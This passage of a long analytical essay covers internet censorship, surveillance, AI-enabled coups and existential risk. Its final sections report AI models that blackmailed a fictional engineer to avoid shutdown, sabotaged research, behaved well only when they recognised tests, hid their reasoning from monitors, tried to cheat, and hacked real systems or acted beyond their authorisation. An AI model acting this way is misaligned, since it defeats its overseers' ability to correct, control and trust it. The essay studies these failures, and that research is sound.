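Knowledge also spread slowly. When a student learned about a censored event by reading foreign news, the chance that a roommate could answer a question about it rose by 12.7 percentage points. In a simulation based on these figures, giving many more students free access still left most of them uninformed, but also encouraging everyone to use it eventually informed the whole student population. Chinese censorship may therefore be more fragile than it looks. However, Chen and Yang warn that their experiment was too small to provoke the government,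 which would probably have closed the gaps if millions of students had started to read foreign news. The students were also young, educated and living in the capital, so other Chinese people might respond differently.

### Dictators who welcomed the internet

In *Empowering activists or autocrats*, Rød and Weidmann studied about 80 autocracies from 1993 to 2010 and found that heavier press censorship went with higher internet use the following year. If the internet threatened dictators, we would expect the opposite, because those who most feared free speech should have been slowest to build it. When a regime's censorship score was ten points higher on a 100-point scale, the share of its people online the next year was about 0.3 percentage points higher than otherwise expected. On average, only about 5 percent of people in these countries were online. The result held after allowing for income,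 growth, trade, civil war and the age of the regime.

They then tested whether internet use affected later moves towards democracy and found no effect. For the last five years of the period, they also listed every change of regime in either direction, counting a country once for each year in which it moved.

| Autocracies, 2006–10 | Moves towards democracy | Moves away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Less internet use than the median | 11 | 0 |
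| More internet use than the median | 7 | 8 |

The table should worry anyone who shares Clinton's optimism, but its numbers are small and a few countries account for several of the changes it counts. Kyrgyzstan moved towards democracy twice and away from it twice. The lack of an effect in the main analysis also has more than one possible explanation. The dictators who built networks fastest may have been the ones who knew how to control them, and the internet could still have endangered less competent dictators if they had let it in.

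The data also stop just before the Arab uprisings of 2011, when protesters used Facebook heavily. *From the web to the streets* (2017) reports that internet use made protests more likely under authoritarian governments, but not in democracies, where information already flowed fairly freely. The two findings are compatible, because most protests do not bring down a regime. Egyptians removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but two years later they were living under another military-backed ruler. In a 2019 book, Weidmann and Rød concluded that violent repression and government institutions affect whether the internet helps the autocrat or the activists, and that the internet's effect differs between the stages of a protest.

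### Facial recognition and unrest

Facial recognition is a clearer case of a technology that helps the state, because the police buy it themselves. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government contracts for facial recognition systems, by place and date. After an episode of unrest, local police bought more of these systems, mostly in the following three months.

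Showing that the systems worked is harder, because police buy them where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that makes people more likely to gather in the street, whatever the police have bought. They found that such weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition than where they had bought less. Purchases by hospitals, schools and banks had no such effect, so the result does not simply reflect how modern a place was.

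Police who bought facial recognition also bought more high-resolution cameras, so the study probably measures the combined effect of the software and the cameras. News reports are also an imperfect record of unrest. Beraja and colleagues argue that Chinese censors mostly allow reports of local unrest, but if better surveillance also made people afraid to talk to journalists, some of the decline would be in reporting rather than in unrest itself.

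The contracts helped the industry too. Two years after its first contract from police in a place with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 49 percent. Many were for private customers, and the firm was about three times as likely to start exporting. In this industry, innovation and political control have strengthened each other, whereas Clinton had expected innovation to weaken the Communist Party's control. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI or that the pattern is inevitable.

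### A long decline

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties around the world, found that global freedom declined in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row. Conditions worsened in 60 countries and improved in 34. It also found, in a survey of 72 countries published in November 2025, that internet freedom had declined for the fifteenth year in a row. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which combines the judgements of thousands of experts, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024. It estimated that 72 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies, the highest share since 1978.

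These figures are strong evidence against the claim that technology's course reliably leads to more freedom. Computers and networks improved in every one of those years, and the share of people online rose from less than a fifth to about two-thirds. The figures do not show that the internet caused the decline. Over the same period the world had a financial crisis, several large wars and the rise of a rich and powerful autocracy in China. Computing had also improved steadily from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s, while democracy was spreading, so its improvement cannot by itself explain why freedom first rose and then fell.

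### The same tool for protesters and police

Cheap communication makes both organising and surveillance easier, and either effect can dominate. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people in a city would join a protest if each thought the chance of punishment was below 5 percent. If the police can identify and punish 100 people, the risk to each protester falls below 5 percent once the crowd exceeds 2,000. A messaging group can bring out just over 2,000 people at once, and the rest can then follow.

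Now suppose that cameras and software let the police identify 1,000 people. The crowd would have to exceed 20,000 to be safe enough, but only 10,000 people are willing to join. Nobody goes, even though the messaging group works as well as before.

The calculation holds only if the police can punish whoever they identify. If courts throw out charges against peaceful protesters, and employers and universities cannot lawfully dismiss them, better cameras barely change the risk. Institutions therefore matter more to the outcome than any feature of the technology. This fits both the finding that 3G reduced approval only of governments that left the internet uncensored and Lessig's warning against trusting the internet's code to guarantee freedom.

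Technology can still make private life freer under a government that allows no opposition. Morozov noted that state-controlled internet providers in Belarus offered customers free pirated films, and that users had plenty of freedom online as long as they avoided politics. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people can choose among far more music, goods and friends than their parents could. But the government can withdraw these freedoms whenever it likes, and the people who enjoy them have no vote with which to defend them.

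### When rulers stop needing people

AI makes surveillance cheaper in a way cameras did not, because it automates the analysis of what is collected. Suppose a government records 10,000 words a day of each person's messages and conversations. A human reading 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes per person, so watching ten million people would take more than 800,000 full-time readers. In 2025 some companies charged about ten cents to process a million *tokens*, or roughly 750,000 words, with a small language model. At that price the same work would cost about 50 cents per person a year, or $5 million in all, which a small dictatorship could afford.

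Surveillance has also needed people to act on the results. Beraja and colleagues report that Chinese police forces with more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and that a larger share of those they hired were skilled desk workers. This is a small example of how machines could reduce rulers' need for people. Rulers have always needed other people's labour, taxes and military service, and people have been able to bargain with all three. In 1893 a general strike in Belgium won the vote for all adult men, though richer and better-educated men got extra votes. In 1918, after millions of men had served in the First World War, Britain removed the property rules that had kept many of them from voting. If machines could do the work and the fighting, people might have nothing left to bargain with.

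History supports this argument only in part, since rulers who need labour can take it by force. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, workers became scarce everywhere. This helped peasants escape serfdom in England, where they were able to refuse their lords' demands, but peasants in much of eastern Europe were not, and over the following centuries lords there bound them more tightly to the land.

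Three works published in the first half of 2025 develop the argument in different ways.

**Gradual disempowerment.** Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humans as a whole could lose control without any AI rebelling or any dictator seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without them. The process might go as follows:

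1. Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and firms that refuse lose business.
2. Wages become a small part of the economy, so governments live mainly on taxes from companies that own AI.
3. Governments use AI in their own offices, police forces and armies for the same reasons firms do.
4. Officials who please the AI companies gain revenue, and officials who ignore the public lose little.

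AI would also produce more of what people read and watch, and become many people's closest companion, so culture too would depend less on human choices. Kulveit and colleagues stress that these changes reinforce one another. People normally use the state to restrain companies, and public opinion to restrain the state. Neither works well if people are gradually losing control of all three at the same time.

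Kulveit and colleagues' account has a weak point in its fourth step. Voters would still exist, and AI advisers might warn them what was happening. The account relies on competition between countries to explain why people would not stop the process in time, but that pressure is weaker where rivals can agree on limits.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine worry more about the people in power. They build on Drago's comparison with oil states and argue that powerful people invest in everyone else largely because they benefit from it, and that advanced AI would remove that incentive.

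Suppose a government spends $10,000 a year for 12 years on a child's schooling, a total of $120,000. If the pupil then pays $12,000 a year in tax for 40 years, the treasury gets $480,000 back. If an AI does the job the pupil would have done, the treasury can tax the AI's owner, and it collects the same amount whether or not the child went to school. The government would then need another reason to keep the school open, such as compassion or fear of losing an election.

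Norway shows that such reasons can be enough. It was already a stable democracy with honest courts and a competent civil service when it found a large oil field in 1969, and it has put much of the revenue into a public fund now worth about $2 trillion. But most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes, and the army still conscripts, so Norway, like every other country so far, doesn't show what happens when a government needs almost none of its citizens.

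Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group could take power long before AI replaced most workers, because AI would need to replace only the soldiers and officials whose help a coup requires.

South Korea recently showed how much that help matters. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed himself climbing the fence and asked citizens to come. Many did, and lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law within hours. The special forces commander later testified that the president had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. The internet helped defend democracy that night, and so did an officer's ability to refuse an order.

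Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could remove this protection:

- *Open loyalty to one leader.* A head of state could order military and police AI built to obey him personally, so that nobody in the chain of command could refuse.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone at an AI company could train a system to serve that person while it appeared to serve its users. If such a system helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
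- *Exclusive access.* A few people could have sole use of the strongest AI for planning, hacking and weapons design, and so gain the equivalent of a huge expert staff that would never leak or resign.

### Replies to the fear

AI also gives ordinary people abilities that used to belong to large organisations. A tenant can get help to contest an eviction, and a small newspaper can search a government's accounts. In 2009 Morozov doubted that WikiLeaks could do much with the 1.2 million leaked documents it said it had received, because making sense of them would take many investigative journalists. Language models can now read that many documents in a day. This should strengthen the effect that Guriev and colleagues measured, in which people learn about real corruption and hold their governments responsible.

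But the same condition applies, because a government can censor a model as it censors a website. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". This censorship may work better than the firewall, because people who reach a blocked page at least learn that the government is hiding something, while a fluent answer that omits the Tiananmen Square massacre gives no such hint. A chatbot free of such rules, however, might provide some of the encouragement the Beijing students needed, by bringing up facts they had not thought to look for.

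Another reply relies on open models, which developers publish so that anyone can download and run them. No government can switch off every copy, and outsiders can examine the models. But open models do not make everyone equal, because a state with a thousand times as many chips as its critics can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model. Open models may protect access to knowledge much better than they protect people against an automated army.

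A third reply is that law can replace the bargaining power people lose. Pensioners already do little paid work, and democracies treat them rather well because they vote. Today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire, which may weaken the comparison, but nobody has to be economically useful to cast a vote or win a lawsuit. Law could also require armies to build AI that refuses criminal orders every time, whereas soldiers have often obeyed them out of fear or habit. Whether the AI would refuse depends on who writes its instructions and who checks them. Someone also has to enforce the law against the people who control the machines, which will be easier while governments still need human officers and taxpayers.

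These arguments make different predictions, so evidence could eventually favour one side.

| Where to look | People are losing their leverage | Institutions still protect people |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending | As taxes on wages shrink, governments cut schools and health care | Spending holds up even where machines do most of the work |
| Force | Leaders get weapons and police systems that obey them alone | Officers who can refuse an order stay in charge, and courts back them |
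| Strikes and protests | Governments ignore larger ones than before | They still win concessions |
| Access to AI | A few companies and agencies keep the strongest systems for themselves | Courts, journalists and opposition parties soon get comparable ones |

The first and third signs would appear late, perhaps after people had lost much of their power to respond. Researchers can check access to the strongest systems every year, and can read a country's rules on police and military AI before any abuse occurs. They will also be able to compare countries that automate at different speeds, as Guriev and colleagues compared regions with and without 3G. If freedom declines wherever governments stop depending on wages and soldiers, even in countries with strong courts and fair elections, the pessimists will have been right that this dependence protected it. If it declines only where courts and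 elections were already weak, the main danger will still be bad governments, which will have better tools.

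## Does technology become safer as it advances?

Cars and aircraft provide the best evidence that technology becomes safer as it advances. In 1921 about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, and in 2024 about 1.2 did. Air safety has improved even faster. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett calculated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, but only one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

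Driving has become far safer per mile, but total deaths have risen because people drive much more. Americans now drive about 60 times as many miles as in 1921, and about three times as many of them die on the roads each year. The population has also roughly tripled, so a person's yearly chance of dying in traffic is much the same as a century ago. For a technology that could kill everyone, the total risk matters more than the risk per use.

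### Why travel became safer

American road deaths per mile fell by a factor of about 4.4 between 1960 and 2012, but researchers can separate the causes only roughly. In 2015 Charles Kahane of the country's road-safety agency estimated that vehicle improvements since the late 1950s had cut occupants' risk of death by 56 percent, a factor of about 2.3. Everything else, including better roads, less drunk driving and faster medical care, would then account for a further factor of about 1.9.

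Even the safety gains from vehicle engineering depended partly on law. By 1968 new American cars had to have seat belts, but in 1984 only about 14 percent of people wore them. States then began to fine people who did not, and use eventually rose to about 90 percent, though the belt itself had hardly changed. A belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of dying by about 45 percent, so belts prevent about 6 percent of deaths if 14 percent of occupants wear them and about 40 percent if 90 percent do. Engineering and law multiplied each other's effects, so it makes little sense to credit each with a separate share.

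The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that federal car safety standards had saved no lives overall, because drivers who felt safer took more risks. Later studies mostly found that this extra risk-taking offset only a small part of the standards' benefit. Deaths per mile fell by about 3.3 percent a year in the 45 years before Congress authorised the standards in 1966, and by about 3.4 percent a year in the 48 years afterwards. This seems to support Peltzman, but a steady trend can have different causes at different times. The earlier decline may have come partly from improvements that could not be repeated, such as installing a town's first traffic lights.

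Buyers were slow to demand safer cars. Ford advertised seat belts and padded dashboards in 1956, but most of its customers did not pay for the belts. By the 2000s many buyers were comparing crash-test scores, and carmakers fitted side airbags and electronic stability control to many models before the law required them. Airlines had a stronger incentive, because people who fear crashes can choose not to fly. In the 1920s the American aviation industry itself asked for federal safety rules. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that airlines lost market value after crashes that were their own fault, but not after other crashes.

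The evidence on liability is less clear. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied a 1994 American law that ended most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. The chance of an accident in these aircraft fell by about 14 percent, apparently because owners who could no longer expect compensation took more care. The study covered aircraft already in use, so it does not show whether fear of lawsuits had led manufacturers to design them more safely.

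Markets have done less for people outside the car. American pedestrian deaths rose by about 80 percent between 2009 and 2022. Researchers disagree about the reasons, but taller and heavier vehicles are probably one of them. These vehicles protect the families that buy them but endanger pedestrians, who have no say in the purchase.

### Disasters that leave nobody to learn from them

In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. British investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, put another Comet in a tank of water, and raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the fuselage split. Metal fatigue had weakened the fuselage, and aircraft makers everywhere learned from the finding. Much of aviation's safety comes from such investigations, but companies can still ignore their lessons. Boeing designed its 737 MAX so that a single faulty sensor could cause the nose to be pushed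 down, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019.

This kind of learning is possible only if people survive to investigate. It also works best when there are many trials. Airlines make more than 30 million flights a year, so statisticians can detect small changes in risk, but there has been only one history of nuclear weapons. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance of 80 years without one would be 0.99^80, or 45 percent. At 3.7 percent a year, it would still be 5 percent. Eighty years without a nuclear war therefore rule out only very high annual risks.

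Near misses can partly replace accidents as a source of safety lessons. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots about mistakes that nearly caused a crash. But governments keep many nuclear near misses secret, and a near miss may not reveal how the worst case would unfold.

### The argument that wealth buys safety

If people cannot learn from a catastrophe afterwards, they have to pay for protection beforehand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that they become more willing to do so as they get richer. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. Let δ(t) be the chance per year that human activity causes one at time *t*. The probability that humanity never suffers one is

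S = exp(−∫₀^∞ δ(t) dt).

The long-run chance of a catastrophe depends on the area under the curve of yearly risk. If yearly risk never falls towards zero, that area is infinite and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. For example, if all progress stopped at a yearly risk of 0.2 percent, the chance of surviving the next thousand years would be 13.5 percent, and it would keep shrinking over longer periods.

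Suppose instead that the yearly risk starts at 0.2 percent and falls by 2 percent of its value each year as technology advances. The area is then 0.002/0.02 = 0.1, and the chance of lasting survival is e^(−0.1), or 90.5 percent. If society went through the same stages twice as fast, it would spend half as long at each level of risk, so the area would be 0.05 and the chance of survival would be 95.1 percent.

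But some risks come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new invention carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, doubling the pace of invention doubles the yearly risk but halves the time needed to reach a given level of technology, so the total risk stays the same. If inventors also take less care when they hurry, a faster pace raises the total risk.

| Source of the risk | Yearly risk at each stage if progress is twice as fast | Area | Chance of lasting survival |
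|---|---|---|---|
| Living with existing technologies | Unchanged | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| Each new invention, with the same risk as before | Doubled | 0.10 | 90.5% |
| Each new invention, with twice the risk because of haste | Quadrupled | 0.20 | 81.9% |

A stockpile of nuclear weapons belongs in the first row because it is dangerous every year it exists. Training an AI system more capable than any before it seems closer to the second row, or to the third if developers cut testing short to beat a rival.

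Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the yearly risk should fall because safety is a luxury. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of spending does less for them, while the future they could lose becomes more valuable. The parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth 2^(−γ) times as much as before, or about 35 percent as much at γ = 1.5, a standard estimate.

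In their main model, a planner decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. While people are poor, the planner gives up nothing and new technologies raise the risk. Later the planner gives up more and more, and the risk falls. Economists call such a rise and fall a *Kuznets curve*, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed one. Two conditions are essential:

- γ has to be greater than 1. Otherwise people keep wanting more consumption too much, and the risk does not fall fast enough for humanity to have any chance of lasting survival.
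- A society that puts all its extra output into safety has to be able to reduce the risk without becoming poorer. If even that is not enough, survival would require consumption to fall towards zero.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example, the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent today and rises for another 25 years. It then declines, in the long run by only about 0.4 percent a year. Humanity's chance of lasting survival is about 65 percent, and jumping ten years ahead would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of these numbers to make the curve easy to see, but the example shows that the benefit of speed can be small even when a wise planner is in charge.

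Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Aschenbrenner was less confident in his original paper. He warned in its abstract that a catastrophe might be impossible to avert if a larger economy created much more risk and research ran into rapidly diminishing returns.

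### Will people pay for it?

The argument is about a planner who makes good decisions, so it gives people no reason to leave safety to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner. They also admit that bad enough policy could reverse their result.

Some evidence suggests that people buy more safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. In the United States, health care took about 5 percent of national income in 1960 and takes about 18 percent now. But most health spending protects the person who pays or that person's family. Protection from an engineered epidemic or a dangerous AI would benefit everyone on Earth, including people who paid nothing,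 so each country has a reason to let others pay for it.

Spending on the largest risks is still tiny. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this figure greatly understates the total effort, because it leaves out what people give up through regulation, as well as projects undertaken for other reasons that also reduce such risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove the existential risk from AI, even at the low probabilities that the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of such risks, would accept. Ten percent of world consumption is roughly $8 trillion. The calculation assumes that the money could remove the danger completely, which nobody knows how to do, but that assumption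 probably does not explain such a large gap between the two figures.

Competition is another obstacle. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's original paper, includes the objection that even rich countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Dafoe's theory of competition predicts the same thing. A rich country may build a weapon that endangers everybody because it cares more about its future than a poor country does.

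Wealth also takes time to change people's priorities, and AI may advance too quickly for that. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how to divide computing power between safety research and serving customers during a rapid takeoff in AI. It assumes that each unit of service is equally valuable however much AI provides, so growth does not make people more willing to sacrifice services for safety. It also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, so there is less left to prevent as the takeoff proceeds. For a takeoff lasting a few years, these assumptions may be more realistic than those of a model in which people become richer over decades.

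The case for speed also requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly risk is proportional to the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where the divisor stands for protective policies that improve at their own pace. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, the total risk is finite. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and humanity is doomed. AI seems likely to violate the condition, because laws, treaties and inspectors may well improve at their own pace while AI accelerates.

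### A vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2019 that some inventions may be too dangerous for this kind of gradual adjustment. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which do good, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided drawing one more through luck than through careful choice.

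Nuclear weapons are hard to make because of facts about physics that nobody knew beforehand. In the main thought experiment of "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made one at home out of glass, metal and a battery. Even if almost everyone refused, a few people would make one.

Suppose that only 1,000 people in the world wanted to destroy a city this way, and that the police had a 99 percent chance of stopping each of them in any given year. The chance of a year without an attack would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. To lower the yearly risk of an attack to 0.2 percent, the police would have to reduce each person's chance of success to about two in a million. A society could double its security spending several times and still be far from safe.

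Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve their most serious shared problems, and some people are willing to do terrible things. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

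He also considers dangers other than terrorists. Two states might each acquire a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever strikes first. Millions of people might each do a little harm through ordinary business, as with a much worse form of global warming. An experiment might also go wrong in a way no scientist foresaw.

Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. His hypothesis also doesn't imply that people are doomed if it does, since they could respond with far more intrusive policing and stronger global government. Those remedies are close to what Peter Thiel fears most, and they could do enormous harm if the hypothesis is false. Still, the mere possibility of a black ball is a serious problem for anyone who expects technology to become safer as it advances, because any number of safe inventions would be no protection against a single black ball.

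### When more investment favours the defender

Whether an invention is a black ball depends partly on how hard it is to defend against. Political scientists call this the *offence-defence balance*. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker would need a $3 billion army to defeat one that cost $1 billion, the ratio is 3 and the defender has the advantage.

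In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks to show that growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender once it is large enough. On land, small armies cannot guard a long border, so as both sides grow, the attacker can push through the gaps until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole line.

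Software shows the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so attackers can use a flaw only if they have found it and the defenders have not, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of usable flaws | Chance that attackers have at least one |
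|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 9 | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Flaws that attackers can use are most common when attackers and defenders each find half of all flaws. Beyond that point, more searching helps the defenders, but an attacker who needs only one usable flaw still has a good chance of finding one until defenders have found almost all of them.

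This is the right way to look at Kurzweil's favourite example, the computer virus. He was correct that programmers kept the damage small compared with the benefits of computing. In 2026 AI was rapidly increasing how much both attackers and defenders could search. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, which studies how capable AI systems are at tasks such as hacking, launched a service that looks for flaws in open-source software for maintainers who want it. It also reported that language models were making *formal verification* (mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified) feasible on a much larger scale. Proof can rule out whole classes of flaws instead of finding them one at a time, so it could bring defenders close to the bottom of the table. The team also wrote about advanced hacking abilities spreading to more AI models.

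Defenders also have to install the repairs. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows that American intelligence had discovered and kept for its own use. Two months later the WannaCry virus used that flaw to infect computers whose owners had not installed the update, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. AI can write a repair in minutes, but a hospital may need months to test it on old equipment. Even if software eventually becomes much safer, it could be more dangerous for several years first.

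Defences against biological viruses are less likely to develop in the same way as defences against computer viruses, because no company can remotely update eight billion human bodies as it can update software.

### Do companies have enough reason to build aligned AI?

An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues what its makers intend. Optimists expect companies to provide alignment for much the same reason that airlines provide safety. An AI agent that deletes its customer's files, or falsely reports that it has finished a job, is worth less than one the customer can trust, so alignment is partly a matter of product quality.

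Commercial pressure does push companies to fix faults that customers can see. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) notes that Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for users and threatened them with blackmail in 2023, and that xAI's Grok briefly called itself "MechaHitler". Microsoft limited the length of Bing's conversations within days. But visible faults do not always deter buyers. Less than a week after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

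Customers may even reward a fault. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it excessively flattering. The company said it had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which had probably contributed. Users had given high ratings to answers that pleased them, and the training reinforced such answers.

Some faults reach customers only when the stakes are high. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4 did this because most of its safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations and had not taught it how to act as an agent with tools such as email. In unfamiliar situations it fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction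 about rebellious machines. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and used three fictional scenarios to measure how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
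| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | About 1% |
| A far smaller set of examples in which the AI advises a *user* facing a dilemma | About 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging, because training on the advice improved the model's behaviour on a separate, broader audit, even though the advice looked nothing like the tests and contained about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of examples. Training on examples that resembled the tests did not improve behaviour on that audit, so a company that relied on such examples could report an excellent test score while most of the underlying problem remained.

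Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to those used to test it, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of AI, gives another reason to distrust Sonnet 4.5's scores, which is that the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, so it may behave well in tests and badly in use.

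Anthropic has applied the better methods to every model it has released since Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues describe the results as far safer. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This gives developers a new way to influence how a model generalises, but it also means that the examples used in alignment training do not by themselves determine what a model learns from them.

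AI can speed up the research too. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had used Claude to work on ten kinds of alignment failure in other models, such as deception and flattery. Claude's methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between each model's score and a perfect one. They also worked on tests Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, a weaker Claude model spent 60 hours on an early version of a stronger one and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. The researchers found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 runs. They think they caught most of them, because the model usually wrote down its plans.

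That advantage may be disappearing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor. In this respect AI is becoming less safe as it advances, because developers are losing one of their best ways of catching bad behaviour. Lindsey's team is trying to replace it by reading the activity inside the models. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests that the successes in *Teaching Claude Why*, published by the same company seven months earlier, were real but did not solve the general problem.

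Some of the failures have reached the real world. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking, and in the first three cases a set-up mistake had given the models internet access. But Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier models and had not yet managed to fix them, despite commercial pressure to do so.

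An optimist can reasonably answer that these AI models are like the Comet, an early jet airliner. People survived the models' failures, investigators studied them, and the next models should be better. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that he thought most current models were already "pretty well aligned", and that he would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical human. Yet he remained very worried about future systems. Kutasov and colleagues also call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem, and note that a model inclined to blackmail was not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

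Total harm can also rise despite better alignment if people use AI more. Suppose that AI agents do a billion tasks a day and cause serious harm in one out of every million. If developers make them ten times as reliable while people give them a hundred times as much work, the number of harmful acts rises from 1,000 a day to 10,000. More capable agents could also do more damage with each harmful act.

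## What each view implies for AI risk

People who want to reduce the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much anyone can still change its development. Some want to build it sooner, and others want to build protections first, slow down, stop, or prepare the rest of society for it. Each response depends on an assumption about technology's course.

### Building it sooner

Barnett and colleagues want to hasten full automation, though they think it is inevitable. Their position assumes that people can still change when it happens and that sooner is better.

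The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues more fiercely for an earlier date. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is a form of murder. He also listed "existential risk" among the ideas that he thinks have demoralised society. His anger makes sense only if his opponents can slow AI down, so although he is optimistic about the outcome, he is not a determinist about when it will arrive.

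The case for speed also requires that AI would be about as dangerous if it arrived later. If the odds of disaster were fixed, a delay would mostly postpone the benefits. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects this picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, time spent on such work makes AI safer.

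### Protection first

In 2002 Nick Bostrom coined the term *differential technological development* for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. He later conjectured that if people keep doing research, they will eventually obtain every important capability that technology could provide. The two ideas are compatible, because someone who accepts the conjecture can still try to change the order in which technologies arrive.

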